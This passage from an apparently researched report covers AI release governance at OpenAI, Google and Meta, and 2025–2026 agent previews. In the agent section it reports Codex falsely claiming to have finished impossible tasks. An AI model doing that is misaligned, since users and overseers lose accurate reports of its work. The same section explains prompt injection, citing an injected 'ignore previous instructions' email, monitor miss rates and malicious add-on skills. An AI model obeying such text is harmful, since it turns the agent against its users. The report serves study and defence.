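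Altman could have innocently confused a feature that the safety board had discussed with one that it had approved, or relied on what a colleague told him. OpenAI may also have reviewed the other two features before releasing them. But Toner found that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about the safety board, which made the safety board much less useful to them.

### GPT-4 Turbo

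The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much more text. OpenAI announced it in November 2023, and it became an issue in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

The most direct evidence is the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. The court played a recording of it on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. But Murati also said she made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory.

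Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, one of the company's lawyers, thought about the safety board. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that OpenAI's lawyer asked him under oath in October 2025 how he knew this. Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time he had believed that he knew, but "through secondhand knowledge".

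Sutskever's memo therefore adds little to Murati's testimony. It shows she was making the complaint in 2023, well before the trial, but it does not independently confirm what Altman said. It also helps identify the model, because OpenAI's lawyer called the episode "the Turbo matter".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than either witness, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on non-profits, to assume this was true. On that assumption, Schizer said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

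Schizer was giving an opinion about directors' duties and did not know what had happened. Murati's testimony supports the second half of Molo's contention, but the first half conflicts with her reported statement that the model did go through the safety board. The better-supported version is that Altman tried to skip the review, or at least told a colleague it was unnecessary, and that Murati had it done anyway.

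Even if the statement about the lawyers' view was false, GPT-4 Turbo may not have needed a review. Microsoft and OpenAI had tied the safety board to capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of a model they had already released might not have crossed a new one. OpenAI's staff had used similar reasoning for ChatGPT. Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review would have been a reasonable question for the lawyers, so it matters whether they had really answered it.

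### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

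This general denial did not address India, the three features or the legal team's view of GPT-4 Turbo individually, so Murati's account of that last conversation was much more specific than the response to it. Several people in the case also had an interest in damaging OpenAI. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Murati had left to run her own AI company. But she testified under oath, and she included a detail that helped Altman, which was that the model had been reviewed.

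The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It found that he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews. The judge had warned the lawyers at the start that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the safety board came up mainly as evidence of Altman's character.

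### What the safety board lacked

The safety board could only review the models that staff brought to it. The companies surely had models like early GPT-4 in mind when they agreed on thresholds, since they later put GPT-4 through a review. So the rule was probably adequate, but the people running the test did not apply it. They may not have thought of the test as a release. Search engines constantly try small changes on a fraction of their users, and giving Sydney a better model could have looked like another of these.

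If a technical lock had stopped Microsoft's product teams from connecting a new model to outside users until the safety board recorded its approval, nobody could have skipped the review by forgetting about it or by calling the release a test. Many companies already use a similar lock for ordinary software, which stops programmers from deploying new code until a colleague has approved it.

It's much less clear whether the safety board could have stopped a launch that it knew about. If Kokotajlo is right, the board heard about the test in India and let the wider release go ahead. OpenAI's reported warnings about Bing also failed to stop the release, although OpenAI had built the model and supplied half of the joint committee. OpenAI was in a weak position to insist, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it and provided the computers on which it trained its models. A joint committee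 of two business partners can work well when both want to be careful, but it does little to protect the more cautious one if the other is in a hurry.

The safety board kept some records, so Toner could check Altman's statement about the three features by asking for the documentation. But she had to know to ask. OpenAI's own chief scientist could not say under oath whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. One dated entry in a register would have settled that. If the directors had received each safety board decision when it was made, they would not have needed Altman's account or Sutskever's screenshots.

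A register of approvals would not have revealed the test in India, though, because it would list only models that had been submitted. To notice the test, the directors would also have needed a list of every model that people outside the two companies were using, and someone to compare that list with the register.

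## LaMDA, Bard and Galactica: demos held back, hurried out or withdrawn

Google had a capable chatbot at least two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Google executives repeatedly refused to let the public use it. In March 2023 the company released Bard, a chatbot built on the same technology, although two of its reviewers had advised against the release. Meta put a demo of a language model for scientists online in November 2022 and took it down about three days later.

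### Google's AI Principles review

Google published seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on software for military drones. The principles included avoiding unfair bias and testing AI systems for safety. Google also listed uses it would not pursue, such as weapons.

A group called Responsible Innovation reviewed projects against the principles. Its reviewers considered how severe, likely and frequent a harm would be, and what harm might come from not launching. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* explains that the reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. If a new application might affect several products, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business leaders, made the final decision.

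The review could therefore block a release, but many teams didn't have to request one. According to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, two employees said that reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics. Business leaders also sat on the council, so its standards could change with the needs of the business.

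Still, the review did hold back Imagen, an image generator, as Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes. At first Google blocked it from drawing people, even in tests by staff. Staff complained because other companies' generators could do it. Researchers then made 20,000 artificial faces and used them to check that existing software could recognise photorealistic ones. After that, Google let Imagen draw people as long as no face looked like a photograph. It still didn't release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone in 2022.

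### Why LaMDA stayed inside

Google's chatbot, first called Meena, began as a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. Google described it in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena did not meet the principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager quoted in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business' copy of a Wall Street Journal report.

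Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind most modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked to offer a public demo. Executives allowed experiments with Assistant but not a public demo. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

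In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* lists three guided demos, in which users could imagine a place, break a goal into smaller tasks or talk about dogs. The narrow demos made embarrassing answers less likely, but they also taught Google little about how LaMDA would handle other subjects, such as a question about a rash. By the end of the year LaMDA had been through eleven reviews.

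Staff who wanted a release argued that public feedback would improve the technology faster. Shazeer later gave an example from Character.AI, where engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. That is good evidence that feedback makes a chatbot more engaging, but not that it makes one safer. Others at Google were frustrated that the company had done much of the basic research but was not turning it into products.

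Google said publicly that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. Its reviewers worried about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to treat LaMDA as human. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that LaMDA was sentient. He says Google had considered releasing a version that May and dropped the idea once his conclusions caused controversy inside the company.

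Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade blamed the delay on worries about publicity and the memory of Microsoft's Tay. A chatbot that gives one answer also leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.

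Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought only the commercial reasons for the company's caution mattered. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), she said the people warning about harms had never had much power, and that Google was slow because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation. She had left after a bitter dispute over a research paper, so she was not neutral. But if she was right, Google's caution would end as soon as waiting began to hurt its business.

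### The "code red"

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, the same month Dean defended a slower pace. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* summarises a New York Times report that Pichai had moved several departments onto new AI products. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the review of possible harms. In a presentation about the plan, the company promised to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

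Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the message to the Advanced Technology Review Council. Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, attended the meeting and later described it to her staff in a recording. She summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's copy of a New York Times investigation. Walker told the executives to fast-track AI projects, though some said they would maintain safety standards.

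Gennai also met her own group that month. Google scored products in several categories before release, and she said that engineers would still need 100% on child safety. For fairness, she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough, rather than 99%. If the fairness score was simply the share of test answers without a bias problem, lowering the requirement from 99% to 85% would allow 15 times as many failures.

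Other checks also became faster. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told the Bard team to work at "Bard speed" and that legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day.

### A wrong answer about a telescope

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. It gave trusted testers access first and promised a public release within weeks.

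In an advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day.

The error was only part of the reason Alphabet's shares fell. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mention a disappointing Google event that day and a growing fear that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors who disliked the mistake would presumably have wanted more checking, while those who thought Google was behind would have wanted a faster launch. So the fall didn't clearly show Google's managers which to choose.

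A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. But Google had chosen this answer for an advertisement, and anyone could have caught the mistake by looking up the claim, without a testing programme.

### The Bard risk assessment

Google's employees were often harsher about Bard than the press. In February, one wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed. When Google asked staff to test Bard shortly before the public launch, one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

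These individual complaints don't show how often Bard went wrong, but dangerous diving advice is reason for a company to worry even without an exact error rate. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the launch. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" with guardrails and disclaimers was appropriate.

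The two sides disagree about how Gennai described the risks, but she does not dispute in her quoted replies that she removed the recommendation. She said Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to proceed. The removal matters more than the wording because senior leaders may have received a longer list of risks without learning that the two people who had studied those risks most closely wanted to stop the launch.

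Calling Bard an experiment had a stronger effect than calling ChatGPT a research preview. Agarwal, at OpenAI, had felt the remaining risk was acceptable for a research preview. At Google, according to Gennai, the label took away the reviewers' right to object to Bard's release. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive the flaws of products called "experiments".

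On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) warned that it could confidently give false information and included an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google limited the length of conversations and added a button for checking answers with its search engine. In these respects the launch was more careful than its rivals'. ChatGPT had been open to everyone from the first day, and Microsoft had limited Bing's conversations only after they had gone wrong.

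### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta had the kind of launch that Google's executives feared. It released Galactica, a set of language models with up to 120 billion parameters, trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta AI (2022) describes the purpose as studying how language models could automatically organise science. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarise research, solve mathematical problems, write computer code and produce encyclopedia-style articles.

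Users soon got Galactica to write scientific text that sounded plausible but was false, and some of it was highly offensive. Testers described the results as essentially "pseudo-science", according to Silicon Republic. Galactica had learned by guessing missing words in scientific writing, so it picked up the form of a paper, including references and formulas, along with the facts. When it got the facts wrong, its text still looked like a scientific paper. This is a particular problem in science, where readers tend to assume that somebody has checked a properly referenced article.

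Anyone could use the Galactica demo, although Meta named researchers as the main intended users in its model card. In the same card, Meta cautioned against using Galactica in finished products without safeguards, because language models can make things up.

Meta closed the demo on 17 November. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and never a product, and that it made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training. She said people had expected too much of it, and that Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use.

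Pineau called Galactica's launch a "low-key release". That is hard to reconcile with an MIT Technology Review article, quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), which reported that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo. But she had a point about unequal treatment, since ChatGPT also made things up and stayed online. OpenAI had promised less, and many of Galactica's first critics were scientists who could recognise nonsense in their own fields.

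### Was the withdrawal governance working?

There is a good case that Meta handled the withdrawal of Galactica well. It noticed the criticism and switched the demo off within days, before many people could come to depend on it. Microsoft, by contrast, had missed months of warnings about Sydney in India.

Outsiders reviewed Galactica, but Meta learned nothing about its basic fault that wasn't already in the model card. Meta doesn't seem to have had a rule for when to withdraw a demo. Three months earlier, when its chatbot BlenderBot made racist comments, Meta had defended it and left it online. A company that withdraws a product when criticism gets loud enough will miss harms that nobody famous complains about. It may also withdraw something useful. Pineau said researchers were still asking her for Galactica a year later.

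Meta closed Galactica's web page, but anyone determined to produce fake papers could still download the model. Closing the page was an easy decision because Galactica had no paying customers and no close competitor, so it is weak evidence that Meta, or anyone else, would switch off a popular chatbot.

In February 2023, Meta made researchers fill out a form to get its next release, the Llama model. LeCun said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. Someone leaked the weights a week later.

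### Did competition weaken the gate?

Google's release of Bard is unusually good evidence that competition can change a release decision. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had kept from general release for years. The company's review structure had not changed much, but a competitor now had a successful product. Walker's message to the council and Gennai's remarks about fairness scores also show how competitive pressure reached the reviewers.

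People at other companies also pushed to move faster. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI projects.

But a careful reviewer could have had other reasons to refuse Meena in 2020 and approve Bard later. Google said LaMDA had improved. ChatGPT had also taught millions of people that chatbots make mistakes, so a warning on Bard would have meant more to them than the same warning on Meena. However, the reviewers who assessed Bard still thought it wasn't ready.

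Some of the cuts to review teams also had little to do with ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all cut their responsible AI teams during wider layoffs. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Lemoine went further and denied that OpenAI was influencing Google's plans at all, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT rival Google Bard launch was delayed over safety concerns*. His denial is weak evidence, because Google had fired him before ChatGPT existed.

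Google's review process may never have been a strong check on releases. If Gebru was right, it held LaMDA back mainly because Google's leaders wanted to protect the company's reputation and its search business. When ChatGPT threatened the search business, the same leaders wanted a chatbot released. On this account, competition changed the interests of the people who had always made the final decision, rather than undermining an independent safety review. The evidence fits this reading fairly well, although eleven reviews of LaMDA suggest that the reviewers' concerns had some influence.

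None of this shows that Bard harmed more people than it would have after a longer review. Much of the account comes from anonymous employees, and those who disliked the launch had more reason to talk to reporters.

OpenAI has since come under pressure from Google in turn. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" because of the Gemini models and told staff that a new model would be out the following week, Fortune (2025) reported.

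## Software agents released as previews in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released four software agents as research previews, the label OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. It can do harm directly, by deleting the wrong files, spending money or sending private data to a stranger, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only after somebody acts on it.

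| Agent | Preview began | First users | Safety document at launch | Preview ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Pro subscribers in the United States | Its own system card | 17 July 2025, when OpenAI merged it into another product |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | Programmers who joined a "limited" preview | The system card of the model it ran on | May 2025 |
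| Codex (OpenAI) | 16 May 2025 | ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise customers | An addendum to an existing system card | 6 October 2025 |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | 12 January 2026 | Max subscribers with a Mac | A help page on risks and precautions | 9 April 2026 |

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it has opened as one stream of text. Developers train models to give some parts of the stream more authority than others, but the training isn't fully reliable. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as if the user had asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their email, where one message contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and transfer $1,000.

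A prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, works against the user, who may never see the injected text. Anthropic explains that an attack can succeed only if the agent both reads something from outside the sources the user trusts and is able to do something harmful. Removing either condition makes an attack much harder but also makes the agent much less useful.

Borah (2026) complains in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that most security teams assess Cowork as a chatbot with extra buttons. Cowork can browse the web while logged in as the employee, so a website has no easy way to distinguish Cowork from the employee.

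### Operator

Operator looked at screenshots of a web browser and used a cursor and keyboard to order groceries or fill in forms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator asked users to take over when a site wanted a password or payment details, and it declined banking transactions. On email sites, it paused if the user stopped watching.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which came out the same day, reports that OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. That version made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

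OpenAI's main safeguard against Operator's mistakes was to require the user's confirmation before it did anything with lasting effects. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That would leave roughly one troublesome error in every 100 tasks. The estimate seems to depend on users reading what they confirm, which is optimistic when they approve many requests a day.

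For prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 situations that had fooled earlier versions of the model.

| Version of Operator's model | Share of the 31 situations in which it was susceptible |
|---|---|
| No defences | 62% |
| Written instructions to resist attacks | 47% |
| Final model at launch | 23% |
| Later model, based on OpenAI's o3 | 20% |

OpenAI chose situations in which attacks had worked before, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would be attacked. When staff reviewed the final model's failures, they thought only one was truly concerning. The sample is also so small that the improvement from 23% to 20% that OpenAI later reported for the o3 version amounts to about one situation.

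OpenAI relied more on a second model that monitored the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from red-teaming and raised a false alarm on about one in 300 ordinary screens. After red-teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the share it caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The fix was quick, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attempts until the red-teamers found them.

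The outside red-teamers worked in 20 countries. OpenAI advised them not to attempt tasks that could cause real harm, so some built mock websites and mailboxes. The company conceded that their findings might not show the worst that could happen, and gave this as a reason for starting with a limited group. In March 2025 it did more red-teaming before offering the underlying model to selected programmers. ChatGPT had not had proper checks like these between stages.

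Operator never reached general availability under its own name. In July 2025 it became part of ChatGPT agent, which could also use a command line and connect to a user's stored files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes controls that build on those from the Operator preview.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, although the tests have changed too much for a direct comparison. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat and 3.77% of those hidden in material an agent was processing. At the higher rate, an attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, if each were independent. Attackers can easily send many emails, so the rate over repeated attempts matters more than the rate for one. VentureBeat noted that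 OpenAI's results for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, did not include the rate over repeated attempts, and credited Anthropic with publishing separate rates for four kinds of agent use.

### Codex

Codex is an OpenAI agent that writes and tests software. Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT is getting an AI coding agent*, reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were presenting it as the next "low-key research preview", a deliberate reference to ChatGPT. The phrase had accompanied low expectations in 2022, but OpenAI hoped Codex would be its next major product.

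OpenAI did prepare more carefully for Codex. Its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) lists four risks specific to the agent: harmful requests, coding mistakes, prompt injection and false claims to have finished a task. The main defence against the first three was to run each task in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, with no internet access while the agent worked. An attacker could still hide instructions in the user's code, but a hijacked agent could not have sent anything out. In tests, Codex also ignored 98% of injected instructions, some of which were fairly mild, such as an order to give "HACKED!" as its final answer.

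The fourth risk, found in early testing, was that Codex often claimed success on impossible tasks. On such tasks, it correctly reported that it could not finish 15% of the time before extra training and 85% of the time afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) told users that they still had to check all code Codex wrote before running it.

On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI extended Codex to Plus subscribers and let users turn on internet access during tasks. The model could still resist most attacks, but the container had been meant to protect against the rest. The addendum had warned that, without such protections, an attack might leak a user's code or plant a security hole in it.

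Users had to opt in to the new setting, and OpenAI may well have reviewed it internally. But the launch document described a safer product than the one some people were now using. A single review before launch will miss later changes such as the shift in ChatGPT's audience, which happened while the model stayed much the same, or the change in the environment in which Codex ran.

Codex left preview in October 2025. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) says daily use had grown more than tenfold since early August and that nearly all of the company's engineers used it. OpenAI also added controls for administrators, but it gave adoption as the reason for ending the preview and cited no safety result. Google had been similarly vague about what Gmail had to achieve to leave beta.

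By August 2026 Codex had 20 million weekly users, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). OpenAI had combined Codex with another agent, ChatGPT Work, in some of the earlier milestones it published, so the figure may cover both.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and can edit files, run programs and upload code. Anthropic released it with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* called the agent an early product and said the company would make its tool use more reliable. On prompt injection, the document referred readers to the model's system card, which discussed attacks on AI systems that operate computers.

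Claude Code's preview lasted about three months. By February 2026, its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $2.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Weekly users had doubled in six weeks. DoNews reports that the revenue rate passed $10 billion in April, and a data tracker estimated it at $15.1 billion on 10 August, by which time growth had slowed. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

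Anthropic had said it wanted to learn how programmers used Claude. The engineer Boris Cherny, quoted by VentureBeat, said people were also using Claude Code for tasks other than programming, such as planning holidays, cancelling subscriptions and recovering wedding photographs from a hard drive. Anthropic responded with Cowork, which offered much the same agent to people who did not use a terminal.

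Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) clearly warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misunderstand an instruction. It also warned that attackers might try prompt injection, and said that making agents safe was "still an active area of development in the industry". Anthropic said these risks weren't new with Cowork. The post referred readers to a help page for details and did not mention a system card for Cowork.

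That was true of the software, but not of its users. OpenAI's staff had reasoned in the same way when they judged ChatGPT by what GPT-3.5 could already do. A programmer can often read the commands an agent is running, and usually keeps code in a system that can restore an earlier version. Someone who asks Cowork to sort a folder of receipts may have neither protection. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's related argument that engineers would not rely on Claude Code if its output needed constant correction. Their reliance is decent evidence about the quality of code, because programmers can test it, but weaker evidence about the quality of reports, which can look finished when they are not.

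Anthropic made one important change for the new audience. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, found that Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and could apparently reach only the folders the user had chosen. He thought this was better than his own habit of running Claude Code with its permission checks off.

Anthropic first offered Cowork only to Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month, then added the $20 Pro plan four days later. Business customers got access a week after that. Four days is long enough to find out whether a product crashes, but probably not how often it deletes something a user needs. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) had already reported that a flaw in Claude Code was also present in Cowork.

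### What the warnings left to users

The help page told users to keep financial documents away from Cowork, allow only trusted websites and watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought the last instruction was unfair to people who don't program. He seems right, because a good attack makes the agent do something that looks like part of its job.

By February 2026 Anthropic also stated on the page that users "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" for them, including messages, purchases and deleted data, but it told them on the same page not to expect to check every command.

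The clause has some merit. Only the user knows which folder holds the sole copy of a thesis, and Anthropic can't decide for them whether to give an agent their whole hard drive. But users can't control how easily the model is fooled. It would make more sense to hold them responsible for the access they grant, and the developer for how well the agent resists attacks within it.

The clause was still there in October 2026, and by then it also covered scheduled tasks, which can run while the user's computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor these tasks in real time. Tesla also makes the driver responsible for its software's mistakes, but it requires the driver to be in the car.

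The safeguards improved over the same period. In February, Anthropic listed two: training the model to refuse malicious instructions and scanning incoming text for them. In October, it also listed a requirement that the agent ask permission before permanently deleting anything. Users could still choose a mode in which the agent's actions went unchecked, except for deletions.

Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that someone might point the agent at a folder of student records, with no audit trail and no way for the university to see it. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced more detailed logs, including whether a person had approved each action, and limits on which staff could use Cowork. The announcement came when Cowork reached general availability, on 9 April according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows*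 (2026). Business customers had been able to use the preview for eleven weeks by then.

Preview labels now also appear on products with higher stakes. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced a beta that links Claude to users' bank, loan and investment accounts so that users can ask it about their money.

### A stricter review than ChatGPT's?

OpenAI fairly clearly reviewed its two agents more thoroughly than it had reviewed ChatGPT. It tested the products as well as the models, and published how often the agents failed. It had published no such figures when it launched ChatGPT. In Operator's case, it also widened access after further tests. OpenAI still compared each agent with a model it had already assessed, but it also examined what the new product added, such as the ability to buy things.

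There is less evidence for Anthropic's agents. Its warnings about Cowork were more specific than OpenAI's had been about ChatGPT, and the virtual machine was a real safeguard that required design work before launch. But the help page contains instructions for users and no account of what the company tested. Anthropic may have tested Cowork thoroughly without publishing the results.

Published test results also don't show that anyone could have stopped the launch. OpenAI's written rule allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards, in categories covering weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the ability to act independently. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly found that Codex did not reach the "High" threshold in any of three tracked categories. Neither the rule nor the thresholds used for Codex set a maximum for prompt injection or misdirected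 emails. If Operator had been susceptible to prompt injection in 40% of the test situations instead of 23%, OpenAI's staff might have delayed it, but the published rule would not have required them to.

None of the four launches had a published limit on the number of users either. A preview restricted to one subscription plan stays small only while few people buy that plan.

### OpenClaw

Unlike these four agents, each of which came from a company that could have decided not to release it, OpenClaw began as a hobby project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as free, open-source software under the name Clawdbot. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and used a commercial model such as Claude through the user's own account. Depending on what the user connected, it could read email, run commands and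 keep working overnight.

OpenClaw spread in late January 2026. Anthropic objected to its original name, which sounded like Claude, and Steinberger renamed the project twice within days. By the end of the month it had more than 100,000 GitHub stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. Many people who starred it probably never installed it, but very few projects have ever gained stars so fast.

Security researchers soon found problems with OpenClaw. One flaw let an attacker take control of a user's OpenClaw if the user clicked a malicious link, and the project fixed it at the end of January. The bigger problem was with add-ons called skills, which people shared through a public directory, ClawHub. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and tricked users into installing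 software that stole passwords.

Managers at several technology companies, including Meta, told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work computers. China's industry ministry warned in early February that badly configured copies could expose users to attacks and leaks. In March the Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office machines, while a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on it. These responses dealt with where people could run OpenClaw, because its release could no longer be reversed.

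### Who could have reviewed it?

The companies that supplied OpenClaw's models would have had difficulty reviewing it, because each user brought their own account. A supplier saw thousands of separate customers and could not easily tell what their agents were connected to. Until March 2023 OpenAI required approval for each product built on its API, and a reviewer would surely have had questions about OpenClaw, but that system assumed that each product had one owner with one account. If a supplier had blocked OpenClaw, many users could have switched to another company's model or to one with open weights. A supplier is better placed to make the model itself harder to fool, which protects users of every agent built on it, including agents the supplier doesn't know about.

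ClawHub was better placed to run something like a release gate, because it could refuse a skill before anyone downloaded it. In February, after the findings about malicious skills, the project began scanning submissions with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. The scans should catch known malicious programs but will be less effective against skills written mostly as plain-English instructions, because "send a copy of the report to this address" could be either a useful feature or a way to steal data.

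Users decided what OpenClaw could access. A careful user could run it on a spare computer with its own email account, and an employer could forbid it. But much of its appeal came from connecting it to everything, and the people who did so were often relying on strangers' enthusiasm. Users can reasonably serve as the last check on what such software can access, but they are poorly suited to be the first check on whether it is sound.

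Steinberger could have shipped OpenClaw with tighter default settings, and later versions added protections. But he was one person giving away his own work, and nobody else had to approve the release. In February he joined OpenAI and said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. A foundation can require a second person to approve each change, but it can't control copies that people have already installed and modified.

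## Gemini 2.5 Pro and whether a preview counts as a release

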